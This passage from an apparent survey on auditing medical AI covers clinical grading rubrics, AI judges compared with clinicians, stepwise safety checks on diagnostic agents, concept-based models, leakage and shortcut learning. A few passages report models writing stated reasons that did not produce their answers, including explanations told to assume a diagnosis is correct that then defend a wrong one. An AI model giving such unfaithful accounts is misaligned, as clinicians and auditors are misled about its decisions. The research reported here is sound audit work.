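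These scores compare written replies, not medical care. A physician who gives a short, correct answer loses points for every rubric item she did not think worth mentioning. Models can gain points by writing more, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A rubric can only penalise the errors that its items cover. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Rubrics Fail*. They had o3 answer medical questions, then had another model insert one error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

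The team then scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, the most common result was a tie. The team calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. On this measure, a useless rubric would get 0.5 and a perfect rubric would get 1. HealthBench got only 0.599. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because its rubrics had about two items per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

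Wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed they were serious. Suppose the reply in the chest-pain example also recommends 300 mg of aspirin, and someone changes this to 30,000 mg. None of the rubric's three items mentions a dose, so the score is still 12.5%, even if the grader marks every item correctly.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a rubric item for each type of error, caught 90.6% of the invented evidence but also flagged many genuine studies as inventions, especially recent ones. The second was to search for evidence on each claim in the answer. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method selected the planted error for checking 88.7% of the time and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. It also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers,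 though some of these may have been real errors, since nobody had verified the originals.

### Checking every decision in a case

Grading only the final answer can also hide harm along the way. A hospital patient may get the right diagnosis on the fifth day but miss an urgent drug on the first. Chen, Jiang and colleagues looked for such harm in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) by replaying 300 cases in stages. They took 96 cases from the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and 108 from ASCENT, a public collection of teaching cases.

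In the hospital cases, each stage after admission was usually a day with new test results. The AI system saw only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, not what the patient's doctors had thought or planned. At each stage it recommended tests and treatments and decided whether the patient could go home, and at the last stage it gave a final diagnosis. The team tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four of them on the other two sets.

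Raters gave each part of a decision two scores, one for clinical validity (from 0, unacceptable, to 2, acceptable) and one for potential harm (from 0, none, to 3, severe). A part could do well on one score and badly on the other, as with an unnecessary but harmless test or a defensible but risky treatment. The whole decision received the worst score of any of its parts, and the team called it potentially unsafe if the harm score was 2 or more.

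An AI judge scored every decision, using a rubric that physicians had written for each disease. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then independently scored a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled their largest disagreements. The team used these human scores to correct the judge's rates.

The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, except for the last column, which is calculated from the size of each collection.

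| Source | Runs with a potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval) | Runs with an unacceptable decision | Average stages per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) | 24.8% | 4.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) | 51.0% | 5.8 |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) | 24.3% | 2.7 |

Even the most accurate systems made potentially unsafe decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. The share of risky decisions also rose during the stay, from 23% at admission to 29% for the last decisions before discharge.

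The differences between the three sources are harder to interpret. A single unsafe decision is enough to count against a run, so longer cases have more chances to fail. If each decision independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, 36% of runs with two decisions before the final one would contain an unsafe decision, compared with 67% of runs with five. The team also did not test the same systems on all three sources. The main results do not include a rate for the doctors who treated these patients, so they cannot show whether the systems were more or less safe than ordinary care.

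Chen and colleagues also tested how a system responds when someone objects to its first error. When told only that its decision had been rejected, the system fixed the error in 24.8% of 150 cases. When the feedback explained the problem and the right action, it did so in 73.6%. But a new, unrelated safety problem followed within two stages in 30.2% of cases after an explained correction, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. An auditor who tests corrections should therefore follow the case for several more decisions.

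### AI graders compared with clinicians

Chen and colleagues needed human scores because their AI judge assessed harm poorly. Its agreement with the physicians' reference (kappa) was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was unacceptable and 0.21 on whether it was potentially unsafe. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the reference.

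Clinicians also disagree about harm. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their kappa for potential harm was only 0.16. The 55.2% figure therefore depends on who rated the errors and how the senior physicians settled disputes, and another panel could have reached a noticeably different figure.

Agreement is higher on narrower questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct, and their average kappa was between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on which model wrote the answers. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, four AI graders agreed with physicians on 70.5% to 77.8% of 1,013 rubric items.

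*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) reported worse results in Rwanda. Local clinicians and five language models had answered clinical questions from community health workers. Six other Rwandan clinicians rated about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as logical reasoning and likelihood of harm. Two clinicians rated each answer, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five AI judges rated the same answers on the same criteria.

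The team counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very probably within 0.2 points of theirs. The best single judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and a weighted combination of judges met it on five. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria and Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient on eight. All the judges failed on demographic bias, where they gave nearly every answer a perfect score although the clinicians had found problems.

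| Study | Question for the graders | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between AI graders and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench data | Does the answer meet this item? | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| *NPCBench* | Does the answer meet this item? | – | Kappa 0.39–0.55 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Is the answer correct? | Kappa 0.56–0.66 | – |
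| Williams and colleagues | How good is the answer on each of 11 criteria? | Kappa 0.32 | Kappa 0.22 |
| Chen and colleagues | Is the decision potentially unsafe? | Kappa 0.16 (pilot) | Kappa 0.21 |

The team compared the judge with a reference that combined several people's scores. Such a reference varies less than any one person's scores, so the last row does not mean that the judge was more reliable than a clinician.

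The form of the rubric probably explains part of the difference between the HealthBench and Rwanda results. A HealthBench item might be whether the answer names a certain drug and dose, which a grader can check in the text. With a criterion such as "alignment with medical consensus", the grader must decide what the consensus is. Williams and colleagues also note that their judges received no Rwandan guidelines, and that a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap.

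Human and AI graders both have biases. In Rwanda, the clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians, while most of the AI judges favoured long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did. A clinician's rating cost about $9.17 per answer, at least 75 times as much as an AI judge's.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined what happens when a hospital saves money by replacing its expert panel with AI judges. They used German clinical texts and tested six open models, since privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. Replacing the panel changed 57.2% of the category scores, and the AI judges missed 10.2% of the clinical errors. That was close to the best result on errors; the weakest judge found only 13% of them. When the judges had to choose the better of two texts,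 they reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases when the order was swapped.

AI graders can do better on a task that developers have prepared them for. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a judge that reached a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, on 82,500 decisions about rubric items. But a high overall score can hide lower agreement on some kinds of item. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on items that earn points (AC1 0.768) than on items that lose them (0.920). If few answers met the penalty items, the 0.920 may partly reflect AC1's tendency to be high when findings are rare. An auditor who uses an AI grader should therefore have clinicians mark a sample and report agreement separately for each kind of item.

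### Grading BI-RADS reasoning in three parts

A single total score does not show where a model's reasoning went wrong. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric, developed by a radiologist, that scores three parts of a BI-RADS assessment separately.

- **Interpretation** is the share of the named descriptors whose meaning the text explains correctly, such as that a spiculated margin suggests cancer.
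- **Integration** measures whether the text combines the descriptors coherently and resolves conflicts between benign and suspicious ones.
- **Category** measures whether the final BI-RADS category follows from the descriptors. A wrong category still earns 0.8 if it has the right implication, for example 4C instead of 5.

A radiologist who did not know the biopsy results scored 20 randomly chosen cases. The team also measured how well each system separated cancers from benign lesions on larger test sets. The table gives the results for ultrasound.

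| System | Interpretation | Integration | Category | Cancers detected | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 17.5% | 15% | 0% | 33% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 35% | 85% |
| Image classifier with Qwen3-8B | 98.4% | 86.3% | 73% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| MedCBR, the team's system | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86% | 82.5% | 94.3% |

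MedGemma's reasoning was almost perfect by the rubric, but the model missed about two-thirds of the cancers. On mammograms, it scored 100% on all three parts of the rubric and detected 45% of cancers. Qwen2.5VL did even worse on ultrasound, where it called every benign lesion malignant. With one radiologist and 20 cases, small differences between rubric scores mean little, but the gap between MedGemma's reasoning scores and its diagnostic performance is far too large for sampling error to explain.

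The rubric allows this gap because it starts from the descriptors in the text without checking them against the image. For example, a model might describe a cancer's spiculated margin as circumscribed, say that this suggests a benign mass, and assign category 2. Each step follows BI-RADS, so the text could earn full marks. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that models that interpret the image poorly name whichever descriptors are easiest to explain. The two systems at the bottom of the table worked from descriptors predicted by a trained image classifier. These sometimes conflicted, which made a coherent explanation harder to write. A fourth score, for whether each descriptor is visible in the image, would have exposed the problem.

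Comparing the BI-RADS category a model chooses with radiologists' own readings is a harder test. Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, gave four commercial models from early 2026 a summary of the BI-RADS rules and mammograms of 179 women. On ordinary mammograms, the models matched the reference category set by two breast radiologists in 31% to 45% of cases, while three other radiologists matched it in 57% to 67%. With contrast-enhanced images, the models matched it in 40% to 56% of cases and the three radiologists in 62% to 83%.

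### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even if every descriptor fits the image, the model may not have used the descriptors to reach its diagnosis. MedCBR is a clear example because its design is public. Its image network computes the diagnosis and the descriptors as separate outputs, as the 2025 melanoma system does. A language model then receives both, along with the BI-RADS guideline and an instruction to explain the findings "assuming the diagnosis is correct", and writes the explanation. The explanation cannot have influenced the diagnosis because the diagnosis already existed.

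The explanation can therefore defend a mistake. In one mammogram, the network wrongly classified a benign lesion as malignant. The language model wrote that the regular shape pointed towards a benign lesion, but that the obscured margin and moderate density still justified category 4. The instruction did not always produce agreement. In a test on bird photographs, the language model rejected a species that conflicted with too many of the predicted features. But it could only compare the diagnosis with the descriptors it had received, not with whatever the image network had relied on.

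A high rubric score shows that a text contains reasons the profession accepts, but the model may have reached its answer some other way, as the mole classifier did by relying on surgeons' ink. To find out, an auditor has to change the facts of the case and check whether the answer changes. Developers can also train models on rubric scores, which rewards acceptable reasons whether or not the model used them.

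## What the criteria leave out

An audit that starts from a profession's list can miss anything not on it. The dermatologists in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues noticed that skin texture and tint influenced some classifiers, but neither is on the seven-point checklist. An auditor therefore also needs to know how much of a model's performance the listed criteria account for.

### Measuring completeness

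Completeness is the share of a model's predictive performance that an auditor can recover from the criteria alone. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as:

completeness = (accuracy from the criteria − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose a classifier diagnoses 90% of moles correctly, the best predictor that uses only the seven checklist values diagnoses 78% correctly, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Completeness is (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.70, so the checklist accounts for 70% of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

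Yeh and colleagues use the model itself to calculate the accuracy from the criteria. They reduce one layer's activations to a number for each criterion, measuring how strongly the activations point in that criterion's direction, as with concept activation vectors. A small network then rebuilds the full activations from these numbers, and the rest of the original model produces the verdict. An auditor who cannot see the activations can train a separate predictor on the criteria instead, but that result depends more on how well the criteria predict the diagnosis than on how the model works.

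A completeness of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the model's reasons are on the list. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs yes when an odd number of signs is present, where each sign is present half the time. Someone who knows all the signs except one can only guess whether the total is odd, so completeness is 0. Adding the last sign raises completeness to 1.

Completeness depends on what the criteria can predict, so it can be high even if the model never used some of them. In the welfare-benefit experiment, the six conditions determine the right answer in every case, and the networks were right in 99% of ordinary cases. If measured with a separate predictor, completeness would be (1.00 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50), or slightly above 1. Yet the networks had learned almost nothing about two of the six conditions.

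The completeness score can also hide an outside influence, because the formula compares accuracy and not individual verdicts. If the classifier and the checklist predictor are each right about 90% of moles, completeness is 1. But if they make their mistakes on different moles, they disagree on about 20% of all moles, and surgeons' ink could be determining the classifier's verdict on those. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) describes the score as a test of whether the criteria are sufficient to decode the model's output. An auditor who wants to test this should also count how often the two verdicts match.

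### Three kinds of missing signal

A low completeness score may mean that the model is using a factor the profession has overlooked, an irrelevant factor, or one it should not use, but the score does not distinguish between these cases.

| Missing signal | Example | Does it predict the outcome elsewhere? | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid but unnamed | Damage on an X-ray that no grading scale records | Yes | Test it and consider adding it to the criteria |
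| Spurious | Surgeons' ink beside a mole | Only where the same habit exists | Remove its influence |
| Predictive but off limits | An applicant's race, inferred from other data | Often | Prevent its use, even at some cost in accuracy |

Noisy labels can also lower completeness even when the criteria leave nothing out, because a checklist that dermatologists filled in with errors predicts less than an accurate one. Some omissions are only gaps in a form, such as an unlisted reason for refusal that the lender can write in.

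### Knee pain that the standard grade does not explain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Researchers developed the grade decades ago in white British populations, so it may miss damage that matters in other patients. The extra pain could also come from outside the knee, for example from stress.

In 2021, Pierson and colleagues tested this using X-rays of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the collection that Koh and colleagues had used for their bottleneck model. They trained a network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported. Unlike Koh's model, which had learned to reproduce radiologists' grades, this network could use any feature of the image that correlated with pain. They evaluated it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays they had kept out of training.

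Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than other patients on average. The team used regression to estimate how much of this gap would remain between patients with equally severe osteoarthritis, measuring severity in two ways.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained (95% confidence interval) |
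|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Kellgren–Lawrence grade | 9.7 | 9% (3–16%) |
| Network's prediction from the X-ray | 6.1 | 43% (33–56%) |

The network also explained more of the gap in pain between patients with lower and higher incomes (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between those with and without a college degree (30% compared with 8%). Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain and the grade for 10%.

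The network may have used the same signs as radiologists but on a finer scale. To test this, the team sorted the network's predictions into five levels, like those of the grade, and they still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain. The level matched the grade for only 49% of knees. The network may instead have given known signs different weights. Nineteen measurements by radiologists, including the grade, bone spurs and joint space narrowing, together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. When the team controlled for all 19, the network's prediction was as strongly related to pain as before.

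That is good evidence of a signal beyond the recorded measurements, but weaker evidence of a sign that radiologists don't know. The Initiative recorded most of the 19 measurements only for people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. Part of the network's advantage could therefore come from familiar signs that nobody wrote down.

The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. The team simulated a rule that made a knee eligible for replacement if it had severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. Using the network's measure instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same. The team calls this analysis speculative because it had no data on how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit. The team also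 could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

### Later evidence on the knee X-rays

Other researchers have since shown how easily a network can find misleading patterns in the same collection. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks on more than 50,000 of its X-rays to predict pain and other symptoms. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, reports that networks could also "predict" whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, which a knee X-ray should not reveal. When one randomly chosen patient who avoided beans was compared with one who did not, the networks gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. The figure for beer was 73%, and guessing would give 50%. The networks were using other differences between the patients and images, and the team had little success removing these shortcuts.

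Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identify the clinical centre as a potential shortcut in knee X-rays. Patients and their outcomes differ between centres, so a network that recognises where an X-ray was taken can predict something about the patient without assessing the knee.

Pierson and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They retrained their network on four of the five centres, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each centre, so recognising a familiar centre could not have helped it. The network still explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. Its prediction also remained related to pain after the team controlled for centre, age, body mass index, smoking and drinking, among other factors. The bean and beer results are a good reason to require such checks, but they do not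 refute this result, which passed them.

A larger sample of patients shows the same mismatch between pain and grade. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients of a US health system into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses (*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*). One group had severe pain (8.1 out of 10 on average) but only moderate damage by the standard grade. Black patients made up 54% of this group and about 30% of each of the others. Patients in this group were also less likely to have a knee replaced during follow-up than patients with the same grade and pain level in the older group with the most visible damage.

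These findings are further evidence that the grade leaves out something important about Black patients' pain, but they cannot show whether the cause is inside the knee. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues did not look for new signs in the X-rays or test the 2021 network.

### Race in medical images

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) reported that AI models can identify patients' recorded race from medical images. None of the imaging checklists discussed here includes race as a criterion, so an auditor who looked only for listed signs would have no reason to test for it.

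Race predicted pain in the knee-pain study's data, so a network that recognised race and ignored the knee would have had some success at predicting pain. It would also have seemed to explain the whole racial gap, because patients with the same prediction would all have been of the same race. The 43% figure alone is therefore not enough to show that the network had found damage.

Race recognition may have contributed to the result but cannot account for all of it. The stronger evidence is that the network predicted pain better than the grade among Black patients alone and among the other patients alone. Recognising race doesn't help tell who has more pain among patients with the same recorded race. The network's predictions also remained clearly related to pain, though slightly less strongly, when the team controlled for race, income and education together.

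The finding about race also doesn't show that every diagnostic model uses race, because a network's activations can contain information that does not affect its output, as the work of Rane and colleagues on skin images illustrates. An auditor who has records of patients' race can check whether a model makes more errors in one group and whether it still works within each group. Neither check fully separates race from the illnesses and living conditions associated with it.

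Greater accuracy would not justify using race in a lending decision. In medicine, the case against using it is partly practical. A knee-pain model that relied on race would predict more pain for every Black patient, including those with healthy knees, and would give a surgeon no information about which patients an operation could help.

### Restricting the model to the criteria

The simplest way to exclude unnamed influences is to build a strict bottleneck and accept any loss of accuracy. The loss depends largely on what the model predicts. Koh and colleagues lost no accuracy when they used a bottleneck of ten radiological findings to grade knees, because the grade summarizes such findings.

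*Knee-xRAI* (2026) shows this dependence in another system that grades knees from named signs. Without evidence on joint space narrowing, the system correctly graded 0% of the most severe knees, down from 88%, and 19% of those one grade lower, down from 76%. Removing the evidence on hardened bone below the cartilage made almost no difference. Radiologists also rely heavily on joint space when they assign the higher grades, so the system follows the professional standard closely and would also miss anything the standard misses.

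Limiting a model to professional criteria reduces its accuracy more when the outcome is pain. For 22% of the observations in the 2021 study, radiologists had also assessed an MRI scan. Their MRI and X-ray findings together accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 20% for the network, which used only the X-ray. A model restricted to the radiologists' findings would be easier to audit but would predict patients' own reports of pain less well.

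A bottleneck suits decisions where the criteria define the right answer, as in the Dutch liability rule. It is harder to defend where the criteria are only used to estimate something else, such as pain or cancer.

### Measuring a side channel

Developers can recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel around the criteria, like the one in the breast-ultrasound system of Zhong and colleagues. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a score for how little a model relies on it:

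side-channel independence = share of cases in which the verdict stays the same when the side channel is off

Turning the channel off means replacing what it carries for a given image with information that does not depend on that image, such as the channel's typical content across the training set. The score is the share of test verdicts that stay the same, so 600 out of 1,000 gives 60%. The paper reports a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but its formula yields about 56% to 64%.

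Debot and Marra tested several designs on celebrity photographs and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the criteria contained everything the task required. They then added a penalty for verdicts that changed when the channel was turned off. For one model that judged whether a celebrity was young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty shifted the model's weight from unnamed values to attributes such as grey hair.

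A model may rely heavily on a side channel because its decision rule is too simple, even if no criterion is missing. Suppose a rule applies when exactly one of two conditions holds. A weighted sum of the two conditions cannot express this rule, so a model with a linear verdict layer may send the combination through the side channel. In the digit task, models with linear verdict layers were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. An auditor who finds a low score should therefore try a more flexible decision rule before concluding that the profession's list of criteria is incomplete.

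The score can also be misleadingly high when one verdict is rare. Suppose a model classifies 50 of 1,000 moles as melanoma, and all 50 verdicts change to benign when the side channel is off. The score is 95%, even though every melanoma verdict depended on information outside the criteria. Reporting the score separately for each verdict would reveal this dependence, but it would not identify the information, which could be a valid sign, ink or the patient's race.

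### Finding new criteria inside models

If information that the criteria don't name improves a model's predictions, researchers can try to identify it with a sparse autoencoder. This network converts the model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image, and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable pattern, such as a type of gland or a fold in the tissue.

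*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to a language model for radiology, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to image models. In the second study, ten features recovered 87.8% of the image model's performance on later tasks. A language model judged whether the features had consistent meanings, so the study does not show that radiologists would recognise them.

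In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) tied such features to pathologists' own terms. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged, assigning tumour regions to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. The team's autoencoder describes each small patch of tissue with 2,048 features. Panels of three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes, on 812 tissue samples used for training. Training linked 69 features to six of these structures and left the other 1,979 unnamed.

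The grading network reads all 2,048 features, so the unnamed ones can also influence the grade. To test whether the named ones mattered, the team set them to zero and counted how many regions the network still assigned to each pattern. As a control, it zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matching the named set in number and activity.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in regions assigned to the pattern | Range for the 20 random removals |
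|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

The named features clearly affect the grade, but the table covers only 100 slides. On the full test set of 506, about half of the pattern 4 regions remained after the named features were removed, so part of the evidence for pattern 4 lies in unnamed features. Some of that evidence may be familiar, since one known pattern 4 structure was too rare in the samples to get its own set of features.

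The test also doesn't show whether the named features would be enough on their own. To find out, the team would have to remove the 1,979 unnamed features and count how many verdicts stayed the same, as Debot and Marra do with a side channel. Removing features can also have side effects. Without the features for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, the network assigned 52% more regions to pattern 4.

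Zafeiriou and colleagues attached existing names to features and did not discover a new criterion, but their results show that a proposed one would have to hold up when training is repeated. Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so the team repeated the training seven times, including three runs with newly trained autoencoders. The features for five structures located them about equally well each time, but accuracy for the sixth, a form of dead tissue inside glands, varied widely.

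Agreement also depended on the scanner. With one manufacturer's scanner, the system's agreement with two pathologists (kappa) was 0.80 and 0.75, about as high as agreement between pathologists. With another manufacturer's scanner, kappa for the same biopsies fell to 0.66 and 0.63. Some features may reflect the scanner rather than the disease. *EXPOSE* (2026) looks for such features in prostate images and suppresses them before predicting whether the cancer will return.

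*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that pathologists have also interpreted the features of a general tissue model to audit and steer it. The benchmark instead tests whether a feature tracks a particular type of cell, without needing people to interpret it. This could help with patterns that have a biological basis but that pathologists find hard to describe.

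### Discovery and validation

An audit confined to existing criteria would penalise a model for a real discovery. The knee-pain network would fail an audit based on the Kellgren–Lawrence grade because its output often differed from that grade. Correcting the network to match the grade would remove the information that made it better at predicting pain, and Black patients would lose the most.

An unnamed feature should be tested before it is accepted. A network trained on the same X-rays could also "discover" who avoids beans, and predictive success alone would not have distinguished the two findings. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* repeats the call by Hill's team for "extraordinary scrutiny" of patterns that such models find. A new feature should predict the outcome within each racial group, and at hospitals and on equipment not represented in the training data. Changing the feature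 should change the model's decision, and independent experts should be able to find it in new images with reasonable agreement.

It is fair to demand evidence for features outside the established criteria, but professions have not always demanded it for the criteria themselves. Dermatologists often disagree on whether a lesion has a blue-white veil, and the knee grade was developed in a population unlike many of the patients it is now used to assess. An auditor who treats the existing criteria as proven and everything else as suspect will trust some of those criteria more than the evidence supports.

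Surgeons could also validate the network's measure without knowing what it detects. They could run a trial in patients with severe pain whose knees the network rates as severe but the standard grade does not, and compare knee replacement with other treatment. If the operation helped more, the measure would be useful. An auditor could then accept it as a whole, but still couldn't check whether it was correct for a particular patient. Until such a trial exists, an auditor can most accurately report that part of the decision rests on an unidentified signal, how large that part is, and which shortcuts have been ruled out.

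## When a model satisfies the checklist but decides on other grounds

An auditor can look for an unlisted influence when a model's output departs from the profession's criteria, as the knee-pain network's did. The influence is harder to find when the model appears to satisfy every criterion. It may be hidden unintentionally, when a criterion's score carries extra information, a language model writes reasons that did not produce its answer, or training rewards a model for satisfying the checklist without improving its decisions. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

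### Leakage through a criterion's score

A dermatologist records a blue-white veil as present or absent, but a concept bottleneck model usually gives it a score between 0 and 1. Suppose one mole scores 0.71 and another 0.79. Anyone reading the output would conclude that both have a veil, and suppose both do. The verdict network, however, receives the exact numbers. If moles with surgeons' ink tend to score slightly higher, it may learn a rule such as:

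score = 50 × (veil − 0.75)

The first mole gets a score of −2, which means a 12% probability of melanoma, and the second gets +2, which means 88%. The model was right about both veils, and its verdict depended only on the veil score, but the ink still caused the difference between the two verdicts. This is called leakage, where information outside a criterion's meaning reaches the decision through the criterion's predicted score.

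Setting both veil scores to their true value of 1 would expose the problem, because it raises both probabilities of melanoma to almost 100% even though the model had not made a mistake about either veil.

Joint training encourages leakage because moving the veil score from 0.71 to 0.79 hardly affects the concept loss but can greatly improve the verdict. Training the two parts separately does not prevent leakage, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed with handwritten digits. The model classified digits as odd or even from two criteria, "is a four" and "is a five". The team removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true value of both criteria was always "no", and anyone who knew only those values would have had to guess. The verdict network was still right 69% of the time.

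The image network had learned the criteria without any training on the odd-or-even task. But its probabilities depended on how closely each digit resembled a four or a five, which helped the verdict network identify the digit.

In another experiment, the right verdict was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the team gave the model only two of them as criteria. Someone who knew the true values of those two could rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time. Each of its two criterion scores also predicted the missing third fact, scoring about 75% on the same measure, where chance is 50%. Professional lists are often incomplete, so there is a realistic danger that scores for the listed criteria will also carry information about factors the list omits.

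*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using biopsy criteria such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

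### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a criterion's predicted score with its true value:

leakage = (information about the diagnosis in the predicted score − information in the true value) / total uncertainty about the diagnosis

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the true veil value removes 20% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis and the predicted score removes 50%, leakage is 0.30. A negative result counts as zero because it means the model has learned the criterion badly. A second measure compares how much the predicted scores for two criteria reveal about each other with how much the criteria's true values do.

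Leakage may not show up in accuracy at all. On pictures of simple shapes, the team compared two models that both got nearly every criterion and verdict right. When they replaced the models' predicted criterion values with the true ones, one model did as well as a verdict network trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

A large loss of this kind is strong evidence of leakage, but a model that passes the correction test may still leak. The leakage score is an imperfect substitute. In eight tests, its correlation with the loss of accuracy after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was lowest for skin lesions, the only medical images in the comparison.

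An auditor can also check whether a model's scores on the least relevant criteria contain more information about the right answer than they should. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the criteria by how strongly their true values correlate with the right answer, then predicts the answer from the lowest-ranked ones. If the model's scores on those criteria predict the answer better than the true values do, the scores contain information beyond the criteria themselves.

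A model can have a low leakage score because its verdict does not depend on its criteria. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for three others. The low-scoring design predicted the answer from the image instead of from its criteria, so its criterion scores had little opportunity to leak.

### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the verdict network receives it. The scores 0.71 and 0.79 both become 1, and the two moles get the same verdict. Parisini and colleagues measured practically no leakage in independently trained models that used yes/no values. But rounding discards legitimate doubt, so a barely visible veil counts as much as an obvious one. Rounding also may not be enough when there are many criteria. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no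 criteria could together reveal more about an image than expected.

Another option is to give the concept loss more weight in training. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made the models perform poorly on the task itself.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty to training. A small extra network predicts the model's internal value for a criterion from the criterion's true value. Any part of the internal value that the network cannot predict must come from something other than the criterion, and the penalty discourages the model from keeping that part.

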